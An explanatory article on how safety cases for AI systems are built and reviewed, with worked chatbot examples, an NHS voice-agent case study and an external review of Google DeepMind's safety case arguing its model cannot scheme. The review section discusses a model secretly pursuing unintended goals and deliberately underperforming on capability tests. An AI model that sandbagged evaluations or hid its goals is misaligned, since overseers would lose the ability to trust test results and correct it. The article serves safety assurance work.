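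*Assurance 2.0* (2020) builds on CAE and makes it stricter. A safety case uses five standard kinds of step, and most steps should be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. A deductive step often needs a side claim stating why it is valid. Suppose the company shows that the assistant handles disclosures well both in new conversations and in ones that draw on memory. To conclude that it does so in all conversations, the company needs the side claim that there are no other kinds. If it later adds group chats, the side claim becomes false, and everyone can see which step fails.

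Authors also have to say how strongly each piece of evidence confirms a claim. One simple measure is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An assistant that fails 0.2 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of completing 299 independent conversations without a failure, while one that fails 2 percent of the time has a 0.24 percent chance. A clean result is therefore about 230 times as likely with the safer assistant. But if the grader passes everything, a clean result is equally likely with both assistants, so it doesn't help confirm the claim.

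Finally, the team looks for defeaters and records how it dealt with each one. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a transcript in which the assistant ignored a disclosure. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as a sign that the grader misses half of these failures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that the team may respond to a doubt by adding claims or evidence to the case, or may judge that the doubt doesn't apply. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

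### From "no failures" to "safe enough"

The company has a fact about 1,000 transcripts and wants to use it to support a claim about the people who will use the system. Each step in that argument adds an assumption.

| Claim | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|
| The grader found no failures in 1,000 test conversations | None, if the records are accurate |
| The assistant made few or no mistakes in those conversations | Grader: it catches most real failures |
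| The assistant fails in fewer than 1% of conversations with a disclosure | Coverage: the scenarios include the disclosures people make, in realistic proportions |
| The version that customers get also stays below 1% | Configuration: nothing important changes between testing and release |
| It stays below 1% with real people | Users: real people are no harder to help than simulated ones |
| It will still be below 1% next year | Time: the product and the way people use it stay similar |
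| That rate is acceptable | A judgement about how much risk the benefits justify |

The grader assumption is hard to settle because experts disagree about what a failure is. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was. A model grader's ratings were at least as consistent with the clinicians' as the clinicians' were with one another's, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.41 respectively (1 would be a perfect match). Correlations this low are a weak basis for a claim about 1 percent of conversations, because two clinicians could easily disagree about whether a given reply was a failure. Narrow questions made VERA-MH's clinicians and grader more consistent, and they would help here too.

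Coverage depends on what people will use the system for. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) calls this the operational profile, meaning which demands occur and how often. It cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. A user whose questions were nine-tenths like the first test would get about 87 percent of answers right, and a user with the opposite mix about 59 percent. That study, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), simulated its usage profiles because it had no real usage data.

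A team that is unsure of the profile can include that uncertainty in its final claim, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does for groups of AI agents. The team divides possible conversations into kinds and weights each kind's failure rate by its share of real use. In the earlier reweighting example, the assistant failed 0.2 percent of direct disclosures and 4 percent of indirect ones, and one in ten disclosures was indirect. If that share comes from a log with only 20 disclosures, two of them indirect, the true share of indirect disclosures could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 percent. The overall failure rate could then be between 0.25 and 1.4 percent, so the company can't yet claim to be below its limit.

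The easiest assumption to check is that the configuration has not changed since the test, because the company only has to compare the settings it recorded then with those of the release. The company has less control over a model that a supplier runs and may update, so its contract with the supplier should require notice of changes.

The clinicians in the chatbot audit rated only 1 percent of the simulated exchanges as clearly artificial, but a realistic conversation can still be too easy a test. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots failed more often on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse when simulated teenagers pushed back against the chatbots' limits. A test in which every simulated user accepts the first refusal will miss such failures.

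Tests can miss problems that develop over time, even if the company never changes the product. Salmani and Lewis mention a Belgian case in which a user died by suicide after six weeks of talking to a chatbot called Eliza. An hour-long test conversation can't show what would happen over six weeks. Memory between conversations also makes the usual statistics less reliable, because they treat conversations as independent, while a bad reply on Monday can affect every later conversation with the same person. Statisticians have models for such dependence, but the reading-test study only outlines how to add it to its own method.

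The last step is to decide whether the ten or so failures a month that the limit allows are acceptable, which the company can't determine by testing. The number has to be accompanied by the definition of failure, because in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), changing the definition also changed how models compared with one another.

### Which arguments test conversations can support

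Safety cases combine several lines of argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several types, including arguments about what a system can do, comparisons with another system, and explanations of why a system is safe. Four arguments are common for chatbots, and multi-turn tests support some of them much more than others.

The first argument is that the system cannot cause the harm. If true, this is a strong argument, because no user can trigger the harm by accident or on purpose. A chatbot that can only choose from prewritten replies cannot invent a diet plan, although the prewritten replies may still be harmful. A language model can write almost anything, so the invented company can't use this argument for bad replies to a disclosure. Even thousands of clean transcripts support a claim of inability only weakly, since the testers may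 not have tried hard enough, and one transcript showing the harm can refute it. The argument works better for tools. If the assistant has no access to a pharmacy's ordering system, the access settings are better evidence of that than any conversation.

A more promising argument is that safeguards prevent the harm. Ash, the mental health assistant that Stamatis and colleagues studied, has two layers of safeguards. The model itself handles signs of suicide risk, and a separate safety system trained on real usage data also monitors for them. Multi-turn tests can check each layer alone and both together.

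The company should test the layers together, because multiplying their separate failure rates can greatly understate how often they all fail. Suppose one in ten disclosures is indirect, and each of two layers misses half of the indirect ones and none of the direct ones. Each layer then misses 5 percent of all disclosures, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.25 percent. But all the misses are among the indirect disclosures. Even if the layers fail independently on those, a quarter of them get past both layers, which is 2.5 percent of all disclosures and ten times the calculated rate.

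The company could also argue that it will detect harm and limit it, for example by alerting a trained member of staff. Test conversations can show whether the alert goes off. Drills, staff rotas and records of real incidents are needed to show whether somebody answers it, including at night, and reaches the user in time.

The remaining argument is that the system is no worse than what it replaces. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that detects wildfires. One requirement is that it raise no more false alarms than the existing service's average of 52 a month. Running the same conversations on the old and new versions of a chatbot supports a similar claim that the new version is no worse. It is harder to say what a general-purpose assistant replaces for someone in a crisis, since that person might otherwise have searched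 the web, called a friend or told nobody.

### How the BIG argument joins the model to the product

A supplier may have good evidence about a model, but a company that builds a product on that model needs to make a claim about the product. Habli and colleagues propose connecting the two with an argument they call BIG because it is balanced (it weighs safety against other values), integrated (it joins social and technical claims) and grounded (it keeps established safety engineering methods).

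The argument has three levels. The top level is an ethics argument about whether using the system is justified. The middle level is a system argument that covers the whole product in its setting. The bottom level contains arguments about the models inside the product, with one template for models built for a single purpose and another for general-purpose models. Safety requirements pass down from the system to the models, and evidence about the models supports the claims at the higher levels.

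The clearest example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. One hazard is a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. On the same 2,160 patient cases, the AI recommended a large change in 35 percent and clinicians in 3 percent. The researchers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a penalty to its training,

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0),

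where λ sets the strength of the penalty and doses are in micrograms per kilogram per minute. A change of up to 0.75 costs nothing, and larger changes cost more and more. After retraining, the AI recommended large changes in 8 percent of cases. The clinical hazard had become part of the model's training objective, and the result could go back into the safety case. But 8 percent is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, so the system argument would need a further safeguard or a reason to accept the difference.

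The invented company uses a general-purpose model. For such models, Habli and colleagues use GSN to redraw the building blocks of the 2024 *Safety Cases* report. For each worrying capability, the person writing the safety case argues either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The controls can include trustworthy behaviour by the model and oversight by other AI systems that people have reason to trust. They also stress that a model causes harm only when it is used in a particular setting. A supplier's finding that its model rarely encourages self-harm is therefore useful to the company only if the finding still holds with the company's instructions, memory and filter.

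The system argument must also cover use outside the intended setting. The company says its assistant is for adults who write in English, but the argument must still address what happens when a 15-year-old uses it or somebody discloses suicidal thoughts in Polish.

At the top level, the ethics argument concerns who benefits and who bears the risks. Most of the invented assistant's users get a convenient way to plan trips or draft letters, while a small number of people in crisis bear nearly all of this risk. The assistant could protect those people by remembering warning signs, but it would then be storing very private information about them. An average failure rate isn't enough to decide whether that distribution of risk is fair or whether the protection justifies storing the information.

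BIG is a template, illustrated with examples from different systems, including a robot that helps people dress. No example follows a single chatbot from the ethics argument down to its test results. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of real systems, and Aftab, whom Habli supervised, provides one that covers the system and model levels.

### A safety case for an agent used in NHS hospitals

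The thesis centres on Hinata, Aftab's pseudonym for a voice agent that phones patients of several NHS trusts after cataract surgery. It asks about redness, pain, vision problems, new floaters (specks in the field of vision) and flashing lights, and decides whether the patient needs to come back. Hinata is a pipeline of separate parts that recognise speech, classify what the patient meant, choose the next step and produce a reply. Aftab doesn't establish that the method works for agents built on large language models.

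#### Finding out how such agents fail

Aftab first built a taxonomy of failures, with categories for software, hardware, users and the environment. It follows a chain from fault to failure to hazard to harm. For example, gaps in the training data (the fault) can lead an agent to confuse the blood pressure drug benazepril with the antihistamine Benadryl (the failure). The agent then gives dosing advice for the wrong drug (the hazard), and a patient who follows it may be hurt (the harm). Accents and background noise count as triggers, since the system should be able to handle them. Studying Hinata showed that the taxonomy had no category for mistakes by the staff who review calls.

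Three prototypes show how small misunderstandings become dangerous. In a symptom checker, a user typed "1" to report abdominal pain, but the agent began asking about flashing lights, with 51 percent confidence in that reading. In another test, the user asked to check flashing lights, and the agent recorded that the user had them.

The second prototype was a classifier designed to notice when it is out of its depth. It processes each message 100 times, each time with a random 70 percent of the units in some layers switched off, and averages the probabilities it gives to 25 symptoms. It then calculates the entropy of those averages,

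*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

which is low when one symptom clearly wins and high when the probabilities are spread out. The classifier was right on 99.4 percent of 1,000 medical messages, where average entropy was 0.098. On 1,000 unrelated messages the average was 2.025. It labelled a question about a microwave's warranty "skin issue", but with an entropy of 2.302, high enough for a monitor to ask the user to rephrase. Questions about microwaves are easy to tell from symptoms, however. A real symptom that the classifier had never seen would be a harder and more useful test.

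The third prototype was the insulin chatbot, which calculates a daily dose by multiplying a patient's weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester. A patient in the third trimester who weighs 70 kilograms should get 63 units a day. If she gives her weight as 154 pounds and the chatbot reads that as kilograms, it recommends about 139 units. Aftab found this hazard by asking how each message could go wrong. The resulting requirements include stating the unit and asking the patient to confirm the weight before the calculation.

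#### From Hinata's hazards to its requirements

For Hinata, Aftab used a similar method called SHARD. The analyst takes each flow of information, such as the patient's words reaching the classifier, and asks what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. Aftab identified four hazards this way: failing to refer a patient who needs care, referring one who doesn't, referring too late, and mistaking the patient's identity.

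In workshops, developers and clinicians rated the likelihood of all four hazards as low. They rated the severity of a missed referral as major, because the patient could lose their sight, and that of an unnecessary referral as minor. The thesis multiplies severity by likelihood to give these two hazards risk scores of 8 and 4, but the risk matrix it cites runs only from 1 to 5 and would give them 3 and 1. Both sets of scores lead to the same conclusions, that the first risk is undesirable and the second acceptable, but an auditor could not trace the thesis's scores back to the matrix.

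Aftab then derived requirements in three layers:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| System | Let patients confirm or correct what Hinata understood; use a fallback when confidence is low; show reviewers the transcript and Hinata's interpretation |
| Model | Classify at least 90% of messages correctly; catch at least 90% of reports of critical symptoms; detect out-of-scope messages with at least 90% accuracy |
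| Data | At least 20 different training phrases for each symptom; retrain every quarter or when accuracy drops by more than 3% |

The safety case, drawn in GSN, divides the top claim by hazard. It then divides the claim about missed referrals into claims about recognition, understanding, decisions and replies. Separate confidence arguments give reasons to trust the analysis, for instance reasons to believe the list of five symptoms is complete.

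#### What the performance figures support

The 90 percent figures are targets that Hinata must meet. The thesis names the test reports used as evidence but does not publish Hinata's scores, and the 99.4 percent figure is for the separate prototype. A model that only just met the target for critical symptoms could miss one in ten reports of them. To reduce that to one in 1,000, the later checks would have to catch 99 percent of the model's misses.

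Those checks include reading a summary back to the patient and having two people review the call, but the review happens only if the AI is uncertain or the call is chosen in routine sampling. If Hinata confidently misunderstands a patient on a call that nobody samples, the patient has to notice the mistake in the summary. Aftab's prototypes show that confident mistakes happen, so the safety case needs figures on how often patients correct the summary.

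Some claims also do not match the requirements they are supposed to meet. The evidence for the accuracy requirement is an F1 score, a different measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Another requirement is to detect out-of-scope messages with 90 percent accuracy, but the corresponding claim is about detecting them with 90 percent confidence, and a model can be that confident and still be wrong.

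#### What the interviews found

Aftab interviewed Hinata's chief technology officer for about 40 minutes and two clinicians together for about 30. All three agreed that the hazards were realistic. The technology officer said that even an answer with 95 percent confidence is "not guaranteed" to be right, and that good training data is probably the most fundamental part of safety. One clinician, a medical director, valued the safety case as a "governance wrapper" that helps a hospital board see that somebody has dealt with the risks. In an earlier interview about the symptom checker, an industry expert said that missed symptoms were worse than false alarms.

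The interviews suggest that people who run such a service find a safety case useful, but they are weak evidence that this one is complete, because Hinata's developers and clinicians had also helped assess the hazards. Aftab analysed the interviews alone and involved no patients, who might have raised different concerns, such as not understanding the summary or not wanting to trouble the hospital.

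### A fragment for the invented assistant

The invented company can now write its own argument. The list below covers only late disclosures of suicidal thoughts, and all the evidence in it is invented.

- **Claim 1:** The release candidate handles these disclosures acceptably for adults using text chat in English.
  - Evidence: Claims 1.1 to 1.7, which together are meant to be sufficient.
  - Open doubt: The hazard log may lack some way of mishandling a disclosure.
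  - **Claim 1.1 (grader):** The grader catches at least 66% of mishandled disclosures.
    - Evidence: It caught 40 of 50 failures that clinicians had identified.
    - Open doubt: All 50 came from an older version, and the new one may fail differently.
  - **Claim 1.2 (failure rate):** The assistant fails in fewer than 1% of conversations like those tested.
    - Evidence: The grader found no failures in 200 scenarios run five times each. The upper bound is just under 1%, allowing for Claim 1.1 and assuming a within-scenario correlation of 0.2.
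    - Open doubt: The correlation may be higher.
  - **Claim 1.3 (coverage):** The scenarios resemble real disclosures.
    - Evidence: Clinicians wrote them from the hazard log, with lengths taken from real conversations.
    - Open doubt: The logs contained only 20 disclosures, so indirect ones may be more common than the scenarios assume.
  - **Claim 1.4 (configuration):** Customers will get the system that the company tested.
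    - Evidence: The tests ran through the finished app, and its settings match those of the release.
    - Open doubt: The supplier can update the model at short notice.
  - **Claim 1.5 (users):** The assistant fails no more often with real people than with simulated ones.
    - Evidence: Clinicians playing users had 60 conversations without a failure.
    - Open doubt: Sixty clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%, and the clinicians were not in crisis.
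  - **Claim 1.6 (time):** The failure rate will stay below 1% after release.
    - Evidence: The company will repeat the tests after every change and review a sample of real disclosures each week.
    - Open doubt: Nobody has shown that the weekly review would notice a rise in time.
  - **Claim 1.7 (acceptability):** A limit of 1%, or ten people a month, is acceptable.
    - Evidence: Minutes of meetings with clinicians and people who have lived through a suicidal crisis.
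    - Open doubt: One participant objected that the limit treats a forgotten question the same as encouragement to self-harm.

Each doubt needs more detail than fits in a list. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why the team raised the doubt, what assumption lies behind it, and how much it could damage the argument. The team raised the doubt under Claim 1.2 because correlations were much higher in repeated coding tests. In doing so, the team assumes that conversations about suicide behave similarly, which may be wrong. The damage would be severe, because any correlation noticeably above 0.2 pushes the bound past 1 percent and leaves Claim 1 without support.

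The company can't refute this doubt with the results it has. It could pay clinicians to write 800 more scenarios, then run all 1,000 once each. If the scenarios were truly different and the grader again found no failures, the bound would be about 0.56 percent, with the same allowance for the grader, and would not rely on repeated runs. No test before release can remove the doubt about real people in crisis under Claim 1.5. If the company goes ahead with the release, a named person has to accept that doubt.

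## Reviewing a safety case for weaknesses

The fictional company wrote its own list of open doubts, so a reviewer looks for doubts the company didn't think of. The order of work matters, because a reviewer who starts with the test results can spend weeks on them before noticing that nobody has specified which product was tested.

A detailed public example is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues. Six people spent about one day a week for three months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, because doing so would require two abilities that tests suggested it lacked.

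The reviewers had little contact with the developer, Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. Some of the six reviewers had never worked on a safety case before, while Bloomfield had co-written *Assurance 2.0*, the method they used. The review therefore shows what outsiders can find with that method, but it isn't a neutral test of it.

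Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just follow the first opinion voiced. The pooled notes already contained many of the problems that the later work set out in detail. A company with little time could get a lot from this step alone, provided some of its readers know AI testing and safety engineering well. When the team returned to the notes at the end, it found a few significant doubts it had never followed up. One was that the case treated a dangerous ability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model may have it in part.

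### Establishing what the case covers

A reviewer should first find out which decision the case supports, since a case for releasing a product has to meet a higher standard than a sketch meant for other researchers. The reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case could not tell which kind it was. The model's published documentation cited the case, but Google DeepMind's safety framework called its approach to the kind of risk involved exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a release decision, which may be unfair if Google DeepMind meant the case as research.

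The main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", that is, even if it had goals its developer didn't intend. Read literally, this covers every route to harm, but the argument dealt only with deception. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the claim included harm from human misuse or ordinary mistakes. The claim also applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run services with billions of users.

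Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either. It had written elsewhere that society should decide whether a harm is severe. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold after looking at a New York law and British government guidance. They counted an incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers also had to work out what the system included. Employees would use the language model with tools, memory, access permissions and monitoring, and other people would set its tasks and check its work. The reviewers divided the system into eleven components. By their account, the tests mainly examined one of them, the language model.

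Finally, a reviewer should establish how long the case remains valid. Google DeepMind limited its safety case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable sign that would show the case had expired. This worried the reviewers because the case depended on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to improve. A safety case should state what would invalidate it, such as the company turning on a chatbot's memory.

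A reviewer can reasonably send the case back at this point. The DeepMind reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of reconstructing it themselves.

### Searching for defeaters

The reviewer then works through the argument claim by claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) identifies three targets for challenge, which are the claims, the evidence, and the inference from the evidence to the claims. For example, graded transcripts could be accurate but still not show that an assistant always offers human help after a disclosure, if every test user wrote in perfect English.

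Two of the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case each took one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. They labelled every doubt with the claim it challenged and often suggested a fix. Google DeepMind had been fairly candid and had already raised ten of the 20 doubts on their published list, but the other ten came from the reviewers.

A good way to test a general claim is to look for one counterexample. Google DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and concluded that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional abilities to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released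 faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike accident contradicts the claim as Google DeepMind worded it, but the Knight Capital accident doesn't, because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Google DeepMind could reply that it meant only deliberate harm, but then it would have to narrow the claim.

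Authors can search for defeaters too, and should start well before anyone else sees the case. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes that they stop after writing each level of the argument and challenge it. He uses an insulin pump as his example and gives five ways to respond to a challenge:

- **Rebut it.** Someone might modify the pump, but tests show that it is tamper-proof.
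- **Change the system or the argument.** Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions to their materials, so the authors add that hazard to the log and a new claim to the argument.
- **Give reasons for confidence.** The design document may not match the pumps that leave the factory, so the authors show who wrote it, who reviewed it and how the company keeps it up to date.
- **Argue from how people will use it.** Patients may ignore the user guide, so the operator trains them and audits how they use the pump.
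- **Monitor it.** The hazard log may be incomplete, so users get a way to report new hazards.

The last two responses promise evidence that won't exist until after release. A reviewer should therefore check who will collect it.

### Weighing the evidence

A confirmation measure, such as the ratio used earlier for 299 clean conversations, shows how much more likely a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. A passed test that looks impressive can still score low if the system would have been almost as likely to pass with the claim false.

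Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that an assistant handles disclosures of suicidal thoughts well. The company reports that it passed a test in which the simulated user says "I am having suicidal thoughts". A good assistant would pass 98 percent of the time, but a poor one would pass 90 percent of the time, because the message is so direct. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the assistant is good is now

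(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 0.72.

The pass raised the reviewer's confidence that the assistant is good from 70 to 72 percent. A test in which the user only hints at suicidal thoughts would separate good assistants from poor ones much better.

| Test | Good assistant passes | Poor assistant passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 98% | 90% | 72% | 32% |
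| Indirect hint | 90% | 20% | 91% | 23% |

The easy test is still worth running, because a failure would cut the reviewer's belief to 32 percent. But the company shouldn't expect much credit for passing it.

*Assurance 2.0* describes a popular measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim, which compares the probability of the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

[*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)] / [*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*)].

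The score is zero when the evidence does not distinguish between the two, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim. The easy pass scores 0.04 and the harder one 0.64.

The measure also exposes evidence that is irrelevant or badly described. In one of the manifesto's examples, engineers have checked their method of judging test results only on the previous version of the system. The requirements have since changed, and the check scores zero for the changed ones because it provides no information about them. In another example, a report states that a system "passed N tests", which almost any system will eventually do if nobody counts the failures. The report needs to state that the system passed N tests in a row and had no other failures.

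*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that high confidence after a test may reflect high confidence before it. A reviewer who was 95 percent sure of the assistant beforehand would still be about 95 percent sure after it passed an easy test. Someone who saw only the final figure might credit the test for that confidence. The same paper notes that a second piece of evidence adds more when it differs from the first. In one set of Google DeepMind's tests, nine of the eleven were variations on the same task, so the reviewers counted the set as about three distinct tests.

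Two of the reviewers assessed Google DeepMind's evidence by asking whether the tests measured the right thing, whether the model had really done badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. They judged that the results moderately supported claims about how the model performed on these tests, but only weakly supported claims about what it could do in real use. They gave no numerical scores because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlapped.

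Both found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". The team recommends trying it if time permits. The team's caution about numbers fits earlier work by Graydon and Holloway, who examined twelve ways of calculating confidence in a safety case. They got implausible results from all twelve by altering the examples that each method's inventors had used. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, their paper, reports little evidence that any such technique would give practitioners trustworthy results.

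The figures for the easy test are also guesses, but if a poor assistant passed anywhere from 80 to 97 percent of the time, the reviewer's belief would still end up between 70 and 74 percent. Rough numbers are good enough to show that a test is weak, but not to support a claim that a system is 91 percent likely to be safe.

### Writing a counter-case

A counter-case is a structured argument that the main claim is false or that its authors haven't established it. *Assurance 2.0* suggests having a different team write the counter-case, since that team may think of doubts the authors missed. Its task is easier than the authors' because one strong defeater is enough.

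The DeepMind reviewers wrote three counter-cases. The first challenged the use of test results to show that the model lacked the two abilities. It had six parts:

- The model may have done badly on purpose, and Google DeepMind had not ruled this out.
- One set of tests covered too narrow a range of situations.
- The other set contained overlapping tests, and some of them partly measured something else.
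- Testing alone cannot show the failure rates, around one in a billion, that safety engineers typically demand when a failure could cause severe harm.
- The tests recorded what the model did, and it may have been able to do more.
- Google DeepMind never argued that test results are enough, on their own, for such a serious claim.

The reviewers say that any one of these objections, if strong enough, would undermine the claim. A developer can address some of them by writing more varied tests and looking for signs of deliberate underperformance. But the one-in-a-billion objection would apply to any developer that relies mainly on testing, however good the tests are. A developer can answer it only with other kinds of evidence or a more modest claim.

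The second counter-case was against Google DeepMind's reliance on human oversight, which the developer had described only in general terms. The third was that tests of a product cannot justify a release without evidence about the organisation behind it, such as how it controls changes and who has the authority to stop a launch. The reviewers stress that the three counter-cases show only that Google DeepMind had not yet justified its conclusion, not that harm will occur.

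### Recording what stays unresolved

The simplest record of a review is a tally of resolved defeaters, or doubts about the safety case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one in which "18 out of 20" means the team has resolved 18 of the 20 defeaters it found. The tally doesn't show how much confidence the reader should gain, and the two open defeaters may be the only serious ones. A company could also improve its score by adding trivial doubts and resolving them. *Defeater Cards* calls this "defeater hacking", a term that also covers leaving out doubts or misclassifying them.

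The paper's cards record the reasoning behind a doubt, who raised it, their expertise, the conditions that trigger the problem, whether the doubt is open, mitigated or residual, and the remaining risk. Many published doubts amount to "Unless it doesn't work," which is too vague to record in this detail.

One card concerns a drone that is supposed to detect all nearby hazards in the air. Its sensors can disagree in glare or partial cloud, and did so in 15 percent of 100 test missions. The proposed fix keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but not every drone can use it, so some risk of missing another aircraft remains. The card also says that delays of more than 1.5 seconds broke a two-second limit. Because the card gives both numbers, a reviewer can see that this doesn't follow and query it.

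Authors should also keep a record of the doubts they have resolved. Hawkins recommends leaving these out of the main diagram but making them available on request. Readers can then see that somebody considered the problem and why the authors chose their answer.

A safety case that lists its doubts still needs to explain why the risks they bring are acceptable. Google DeepMind called its ten or so acknowledged doubts important and said that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers considered the case incomplete because they found no estimate of the remaining risks and no explanation of why those risks were acceptable.

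### Objections from safety engineering

Some safety engineers doubt that safety cases do much good. Their best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A chatbot team could easily make the same assumption about an assistant that has drawn few complaints. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in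 which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

Defenders of safety cases cite the same review. Hawkins quotes its finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if the authors had prepared the case with proper skill, care and attention. This finding is a strong argument for writing better cases, though it doesn't show that most companies will. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases", which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes as succinct, home-grown and "document-lite". The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

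#### Confirmation bias

A more basic objection, from the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is one of several papers in which she criticises safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) supports her, citing research indicating that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

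In a 2014 reply on a system-safety mailing list, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from confirmation bias "in spades" if it is such a big problem. Another post on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, says that some companies present the same material to civil aviation certifiers and to regulators who require safety cases, and that its writer sees no systematic bias. These replies give some reason to think that safety cases are no worse than the alternative. But biased people rarely notice their own bias, so the impressions of people in the industry are weak evidence that it is absent.

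Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but they reject another common criticism, that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Leveson recommends countering confirmation bias by setting out to show that the system is unsafe, as the DeepMind reviewers did. Hawkins's step-by-step challenges have the same purpose, but he has illustrated them only on a simplified pump and leaves further validation to later work.

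#### Cases written too late

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI have taken the name from older industries but too little of the practice. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and testing is only one step. They say AI developers tend to build a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. They also criticise a published template for attaching evidence directly to a claim with no argument in between, the same fault the DeepMind reviewers found.

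*Safety Cases*, the 2024 report that Feakins and colleagues criticise most, deliberately focuses on deployment decisions and notes that developers could adapt its framework to training decisions. Feakins and colleagues answer that this still separates stages that affect one another. Their own example includes controls during development, at release and afterwards, but it takes its evidence from separate research papers, so it doesn't show that a developer could carry out the whole process for a real product.

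A company that buys a model chooses its instructions, memory and filters, though it can't change how the supplier trained it. The company can use the hazard log to guide those choices before testing starts.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so his criticism applies mainly to cases written afterwards. To tell which kind a case is, a reviewer can ask what the company changed in the product because of it. A case that led to no changes was probably paperwork written afterwards.

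#### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A newer worry is that nobody may understand the safety case at all. Writing a good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this evidence is becoming less reliable, because AI can now write a coherent case and companies are under pressure to decide quickly. Their August proposal shares some authors with the DeepMind review.

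One proposal for reviewing a safety case uses two documents. An "Understanding Basis" explains why the safety argument is good enough for the decision, including which simplifications are "true enough". Treating test conversations as independent would be one such simplification. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide and gives evidence for that claim. The statement covers the decision, how it has been framed, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. The decision-maker must be able to explain, reason about, make predictions about and challenge each of these, and revise their view of it. They also list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

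A prediction question about the hypothetical assistant might be, "What would happen to a user in crisis if the crisis-line filter stopped working overnight?" An executive who had read only a summary would probably struggle to answer.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They say it improved the system and the safety argument as well as the description of the decision. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it isn't known whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands the decision from one who has been coached. An executive could also have an AI write the statement, so reviewers have good reason to ask some of the questions in person.

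## Standards and formats for recording test evidence

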